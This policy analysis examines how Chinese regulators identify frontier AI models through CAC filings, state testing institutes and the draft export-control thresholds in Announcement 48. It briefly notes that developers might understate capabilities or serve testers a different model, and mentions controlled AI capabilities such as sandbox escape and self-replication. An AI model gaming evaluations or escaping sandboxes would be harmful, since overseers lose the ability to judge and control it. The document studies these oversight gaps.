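Companies' reasons to understate their models' abilities come mainly from government. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. A company that earns money abroad would not want its model to trigger the strictest option.

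The export rules that the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October would require a developer to get a licence to export the core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top 10 on some measure such as overall performance or usage. ChinaTalk notes that the number of parameters is a design choice, so a lab could build a model that stays just under the limit. An unreleased model also has no public ranking to check against the third threshold.

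However, the draft gives firms only limited reason to hide large models. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an API, and the controls exempt technology that is already public, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains. According to ChinaTalk, the exemption could even encourage companies to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which suggests it is not trying to stay under the two-trillion limit.

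Future rules could strengthen firms' motive to understate their models' ability. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models. If the tiers depended on ability, a firm whose model was near a boundary would gain from a low score.

A company can face these pressures at the same time. It may want to tell investors about its best result and the regulator about a typical one, and both could be accurate. The four causes of low scores described above also give a firm many ways to produce a weak result without lying. No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has deliberately understated a model's ability to the authorities, but the CAC would have trouble detecting it if one did.

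### Relying on the firms' models, computers and staff

State testers could protect themselves by doing more of the work without the developers. How far they already do so varies.

Relying on a company's model to mark answers is the least documented form of dependence. In the clearest Chinese case, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used a Google model to mark part of a study that included another Google model. There is no public record of a Chinese state body using a model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba to mark answers from the same company's models.

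Testers much more commonly depend on the developers' computers. The CAC's test accounts run on the developers' systems, as did the Shanghai laboratory's tests of closed models. In principle, a developer could recognise the testers' accounts and give them a different model from the one it sells.

Fangcun partly avoided this problem by using DeepSeek's public API. DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access, The Straits Times reports. The tests still ran through DeepSeek's service, but the company would have had to identify Fangcun among its other customers to treat it differently. A state institute could do the same, at least for models already on sale.

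The companies' staff matter most in the CAC's filing process, where each developer assesses its own model before officials test it. CAICT relies on them less, but it examined DeepSeek R1's reasoning with Ant Group, an affiliate of DeepSeek's competitor Alibaba. Ant's staff had no obvious reason to go easy on the model and might have had a reason to judge it harshly.

TC260's working group on AI safety depends less on the companies, at least at the top. AI Safety in China lists its leaders as Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and four vice-chairs, from CNCERT, CAICT, the police ministry's Third Research Institute and CNITSEC, the testing centre with links to the MSS. They include people from the laboratories, the police and probably the intelligence service, but no one from a commercial developer. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier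 risks. But setting standards doesn't give the group access to anyone's unreleased model.

### Ways of finding a hidden lead

The most direct remedy is to test the unreleased models. If officials could run the same tasks on each company's best internal version, they would detect a lead before it became public. But they would see only the versions each company admitted to having, and they would have to repeat the tests every few months. China does a small part of this through the CAC's filing, which gives officials access to a model before its public launch but doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Even if Beijing starts controlling releases, those controls wouldn't necessarily cover models that companies don't plan to release.

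Training records would help officials find models that a company hadn't mentioned. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest training runs for released Chinese models at about 2×10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold in the draft export rules. A firm with 10,000 chips, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do about 3.5×10²³ operations a day. It would need 58 days for a run of 2×10²⁵ and about 290 days for one that reached the threshold. If an inspector found that all the chips had spent 200 days on one project and the company had released no model from it, the inspector would have good reason to ask what the company was building.

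Compute is only a rough guide to ability, because a better training method can put a firm ahead without more chips. ChinaTalk also points out that training compute understates the ability of many Chinese models, because their design uses only a small part of the network for each task. The records would therefore be more useful for deciding where to look than for judging which firm was ahead.

China hasn't gone far in this direction either. The compute threshold is still a proposal, and it concerns exports. According to Akin, the registration requirement that took effect on 16 October covers the listed technologies only when a company transfers them abroad, licenses them to a foreign organisation or comes under foreign control. A model that stays on the developer's computers in Hangzhou wouldn't trigger it. ChinaTalk describes a registration form with fields for details such as the recipient,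 the end use and the secrecy grade, but doesn't mention test scores.

Resident inspectors could see things that tests and spreadsheets would not show, such as which model the company's own researchers preferred, how much of the coding it did, and whether the version sent to officials was the latest one. If a firm's lead came from using AI to speed up its own research, people on site would probably notice first. Inspectors would need enough technical skill to understand what they saw, and enough independence to report it after months of working alongside the developers. China has not proposed such inspectors. CNA reports that the country's emerging system relies instead on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

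Protected disclosures by staff would take the fewest resources. An engineer could tell officials that a much stronger model existed, or that a colleague had chosen weak settings for a government test. Officials couldn't measure the model from such a tip, but they would know what to ask for. The legal protection would have to be convincing, because China's top AI researchers form a small circle and a company could often guess who had talked. Chinese scholars added whistleblower protection to an updated draft AI law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, but their draft was a proposal and not a government bill. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* was still describing the country's proposed AI laws as expert drafts.

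## How Beijing has identified leading models in practice

A few public episodes give some idea of how Chinese officials learn which models matter. Between January 2025 and August 2026, there were three releases that Beijing had good reason to notice and one round of talks with developers. In October 2026, two ministries published a draft rule defining a frontier model.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

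DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. That same day its founder, Liang Wenfeng, took part in a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang collected comments on the government's draft annual work report. Most of the world noticed DeepSeek a week later, when its app topped Apple's American download chart and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

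Somebody in the government had therefore picked out Liang before the panic abroad. The invitation presumably went out before R1's release, so it was probably based on DeepSeek's earlier work. Anyone could download V3 and read its detailed technical report, and an earlier DeepSeek model had set off a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024. An official who followed the technology press would have known of the company.

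Officials may have known more than that, since CAICT was already comparing models in 2024 and DeepSeek could have told someone about R1 in advance. But no public record connects a test result to the guest list, and the meeting was about the government's general plans for the year, not AI. The invitation shows that officials thought Liang worth hearing, but not that they had measured his models. By the time Xi Jinping met Liang and other entrepreneurs on 17 February, DeepSeek was so well known that officials didn't need a benchmark to identify it.

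### The talks of summer 2026

Officials had a better chance of identifying leading models before the public could in the summer of 2026. They had been discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since June, according to Gradient Flow, and the Reuters report in July said the talks covered unreleased models. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a compliance guide for manufacturers, describes the plan as tiered export controls on frontier models, covering weights that leave the country and the core data behind them.

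It is hard to sort models into tiers without some idea of how good they are, and the easiest way for officials to get one would have been to ask the companies they were meeting. This is the one case in which the state may well have learned about a model before the public did. But the published accounts don't show what the companies told officials or whether any of them shared test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the state learned.

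Moonshot wasn't among the three companies that Gradient Flow named, although it was about to release the largest open model in the world. The list may be incomplete. Alibaba and ByteDance also have much bigger businesses abroad, so officials planning export rules would want to consult them regardless of who had the best model. But if officials had been trying to find the strongest unreleased model in China, they should have included Moonshot.

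### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If Xu is right that Chinese companies always notify the CAC before a release, the agency knew this one was coming. But Aqib, a ChinaTalk contributor, saw no sign that anyone had looked closely at what the model could do.

Five days after the release, Science and Technology Daily (2026), the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology, reported in *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* that K3's 2.8 trillion parameters made it the largest open-source model in the world, and called this a new step for Chinese AI. The number must have come from Moonshot, because the company had not yet published the weights and outsiders could not count the parameters. A newspaper isn't a testing institute, but this one belongs to the ministry, and it was repeating a company's figure for size in the same week that British and American government testers were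 measuring K3's hacking ability themselves. If a Chinese state body ran similar tests, it hasn't published them.

In August, the developer Z.ai drew attention to GLM-5.3's hacking abilities by publishing its own test scores, and it held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on security. It had released GLM-5.2 two months earlier without any hacking scores. Z.ai may well have spoken to the CAC first, and its later promise to send newly found software flaws to state databases suggests some understanding with the authorities. No public record shows that officials ordered the delay or ran the tests that led to it.

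The case looks much like ChinaTalk's "Glasswing with Chinese Characteristics" story, except that nobody has documented Z.ai taking its plan to the CAC. The delay gave state testers two weeks in which they could have asked to examine GLM-5.3 before its weights were released publicly.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of export-controlled technologies. The revision had been under way since the first half of the year, according to a state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

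IT之家 reported that the public had until 15 November to send comments to the Commerce Ministry's security and control bureau. Two days after the deadline, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) still described the list as a draft in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

One entry comes close to an official definition of a leading model. It would require a licence to export a model's core technology if the model meets any of three conditions: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten place in public evaluations.

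Core technology means a model's weights, important checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), source code, design, and methods for training it or running it faster.

Press accounts disagree about how the conditions combine. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg story, described a rule for models that were trained on "important data" and also had either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten place. That rule would be much narrower than one in which any single condition is enough, and officials would have to inspect a model's training data before applying it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal tre
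 important data as a separate entry with its own exemptions, such as when it makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several safety conditions. Akin, Colville and ChinaTalk (2026) also read the three conditions as alternatives. Bloomberg most likely combined two separate entries by mistake.

### Counting training operations

The developer knows better than anyone how much computing went into a model. An outsider can estimate it with a common rule of thumb:

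training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, or word fragment. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token during training. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct it takes about four more.

A hypothetical model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 40 trillion tokens would require an estimated 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. It would easily pass the size test but reach only 12% of the compute threshold. The table shows what happens when one of the inputs changes.

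| Version of the model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 12% |
| Twice as much text | 50 billion | 80 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 24% |
| More of the network active | 95 billion | 40 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 23% |
| Whole network active | 2.4 trillion | 40 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 576% |

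The last row shows why the two tests can give such different results. A model that used all its parameters for every token would pass both. But Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they build large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

An official can usually find the number of active parameters in the files that come with published weights. Those files don't include the number of training tokens, so the official has to rely on the developer's figure or look for a second source. One way to check the developer's figures is to see whether they are consistent with each other. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million hours of chip time for the main training run. Applying the formula to the first two numbers gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the chip time, that is about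 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, a believable rate for the Nvidia H800s that DeepSeek used.

That makes DeepSeek's account consistent, but all three numbers came from DeepSeek. To confirm them independently, an official would need something like a cloud company's invoices or a data centre's electricity records. The formula also leaves out some of the training. Many developers now follow the main run with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks, and an official would have to decide how much of that to count.

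For now, these estimates don't need to be very precise. The official could underestimate the hypothetical model's training compute by a factor of eight and still place it on the correct side of the threshold. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had crossed the threshold as of 20 October. The threshold, which appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and later in a California law, doesn't currently identify any Chinese developer.

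### Counting parameters

Size is the easiest of the three to verify when the weights are public, because an official can calculate the total number of parameters from the dimensions listed in the files. The download size alone is not enough, because a 1.4-terabyte file could hold 2.8 trillion heavily compressed parameters or 700 billion at ordinary precision.

The official has to ask the developer how large a closed model is. The model's speed and price give some indication of how much of the network is active, but very little indication of its total size. For example, Alibaba didn't publish the size of Qwen4-Max when it released the preview in November, so the Commerce Ministry could not have applied the size test to it using public information.

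According to Epoch AI data reported by ChinaTalk, only four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters in October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models. No model from DeepSeek or Z.ai was that large. The size test therefore missed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had delayed because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. The test did include ERNIE 5.0, although CAICT had left Baidu off its list of leading developers in January.

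A model's size is a poor guide to who is ahead, but it can be used for a model that nobody has tested yet, including one the company has not released, as long as the company reports the size honestly.

### Borrowing a place in the top ten

The third condition relies on other people's measurements. A note in the draft refers to rankings by "mainstream domestic and foreign testing organizations and large-scale industrial platforms", in ChinaTalk's translation. These rankings can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft doesn't name any ranking body, but Colville suggests that the ministries could use Artificial Analysis, Arena or OpenRouter, which are all foreign.

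Public rankings are easy to check, but it is harder for an official to decide which one to believe. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 13th overall on Arena's table and first among open-weight models, so whether it qualifies depends on which ranking the official uses. It is large enough to need a licence either way. A model could also qualify by ranking among the ten safest in the world, which seems a poor reason to restrict it.

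Akin notes that the ranking applies at the time of export. A model under 2 trillion parameters would no longer need a licence under that ranking if rivals' newer models pushed it out of the top ten, much as Kimi K3 slid down Artificial Analysis' index over the summer.

Usage is the weakest guide to ability. HK01's *DeepSeek新模型暴增801%登頂！OpenRouter榜單中國AI包辦全球前五* reports that Chinese models took the top five places on OpenRouter in the week of 19 to 25 October, led by DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, whose traffic had risen 801% in a week. If the 1017 in its name is a release date, the previous week included only a day or two of use, which would explain much of the jump. Flash is also the sort of cheap model developers use for bulk work.

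Chinese state media have cited these figures approvingly. Securities Daily (2026), in an article carried by People's Daily Online in June, used OpenRouter's data to argue that China led the world in AI use. Colville says Xinhua and People's Daily both use the site to gauge how popular Chinese models are abroad, so officials could plausibly accept it as a ranking of models.

But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. HK01 reported that OpenRouter processed 188 trillion tokens that week. China alone was using about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to CAICT figures in IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026), so it used as many tokens in about nine hours as OpenRouter processed in the whole week.

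CAICT could probably produce better usage figures for the Chinese market. From January to August it monitored how quickly and reliably different platforms ran models, including the open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. It found that the same model could run nearly twice as fast on one platform as on another. Those measurements would help a customer choose a supplier, but they don't show how capable a model is.

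### Entries that require a real test

Some other entries in Announcement 48 would be much harder to apply without measuring what a system can do. The draft would ban exports of certain AI hacking technology aimed at sensitive systems. In summarising that entry, Colville mentions success rates at producing and running malicious code, getting past defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replication. Tools that help find software flaws would need a licence if they met set benchmarks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say the entries on AI agents refer to how many steps a system can carry out, how accurately, and how often it succeeds.

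A model's success rate depends on the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, so unless these are fixed, two companies could honestly report very different figures for the same model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built a self-replication test that the ministries could start from, but they would need to settle on one version of it.

These entries are better evidence of official interest in capabilities than the three conditions for frontier models are. They also cover the danger that made GLM-5.3 stand out. The exemption for technology already in the public domain would apply to weights Z.ai has published, but not automatically to what it builds next.

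### Registration and the first approvals

One part of Announcement 48, a registration requirement, took effect at once. Until the ministries finalise the list, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. In official answers that IT之家 reprinted in full, the ministry said it wants to learn about demand for such exports, improve its management and guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with a temporary registration system, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

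According to the same official answers, exporters should judge for themselves whether the rules cover their technology. The form has fields for details such as the recipient and the end use, and a space for exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this space may be meant for open releases and code shared within a corporate group.

Suppose a developer has a closed model with 1.9 trillion parameters that ranks eighth on one table and twelfth on another. If its lawyers rely on the second table, it files no form with the ministry. An official who follows rankings might notice and ask. If the developer then said the ranked model was a different version from the one it was exporting, the official would need technical help to dispute it.

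The forms the ministry does receive will be useful because they should show which companies consider themselves covered and which foreign customers want their models. A developer that registered an unreleased model before licensing it abroad would also give the ministry early notice of it. But the ministry would be relying on the companies' own descriptions of frontier models, which may be self-serving.

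On 22 October, four working days after the announcement, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their technology and authorising its use abroad. The Business Times called this approval. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration differs from licensing, and the new licences don't exist yet, so it isn't clear what officials approved or what they examined beforehand.

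Neither company had a model on Epoch AI's list of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and no Chinese model had reached the compute threshold. If the companies registered because of a frontier model, that model must have qualified through a ranking. They may instead have registered under another entry or as a precaution.

On 20 October, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software for running models faster. Colville points out that the draft counts such software as core technology when it accompanies a covered model, and that DeepInfer supports V4.1-Flash, the most used model on OpenRouter. Under the ranking condition, traffic figures from OpenRouter, an American website, could therefore make DeepInfer subject to export control. It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek's registration included DeepInfer.

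Four working days would be enough for a narrow test of a model. Japan's testers, for example, needed 74 hours to run GLM-5.3 through a single hacking benchmark. But four days would be very little time for a broad assessment of two companies' technology, unless officials had started earlier or already had the results.

### A missing measurement or a sensible screen

CAICT's Fangsheng has compared Chinese and foreign models since 2024, so Beijing's use of outside rankings may not be due to a lack of its own. The Commerce Ministry had no in-house testers in July, according to Sheehan, and three months later it proposed to control models based on their parameter counts and positions in rankings. The draft allows the use of domestic rankings but doesn't require them, including Fangsheng's.

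The other reading is that public markers are a sensible way to decide which models to examine more closely. Exporters can obey a rule only if they can tell whether it applies to them. They can check their own parameter count and ranking, but not a score that a ministry keeps secret. The ministry said it had set specific technical indicators for most of the technologies so that companies would know where the boundaries were. It also said it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies beforehand, so people who know how to test models may have helped choose the markers.

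The American example supports this second reading. The US government put the same 10²⁶ figure into an export rule in January 2025, when it already had an institute testing frontier models. A government's use of a crude threshold is therefore weak evidence that it has no better way to assess models. We can infer mainly that the chosen markers are public and take little effort to check.

A screen is only useful for this purpose if a closer test follows, and there is little evidence that one does. China's existing regulations give the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology 30 working days to review an application to export restricted technology, which would be long enough for one of the technical institutes to do a serious evaluation. But the draft proposes automatic licences for open-source releases and for models that Chinese companies run on their own servers abroad,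 and the ministry says these would go through almost as soon as the company reports them. Colville notes that automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, and that China has no established procedure for technology. He thinks the ministries care more about monitoring exports than obstructing them.

Even with a good second stage, the screen would not identify a leader, because it only sorts models into those that need a licence and those that don't. With just two rankings for each of the five named measures, there would be as many as 100 top-ten places. A Chinese developer with an outstanding released model would almost certainly hold one, as would most of its competitors. A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers would not be exporting it, and so would not have to register it.

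The licensing rule could change officials' access to models. Colville argues that the ministries have given themselves the means to delay or block releases later. A ministry that can refuse a licence can also ask to test the model first. The first contested application should show whether officials ask for the weights and a team to run them, or for more paperwork.
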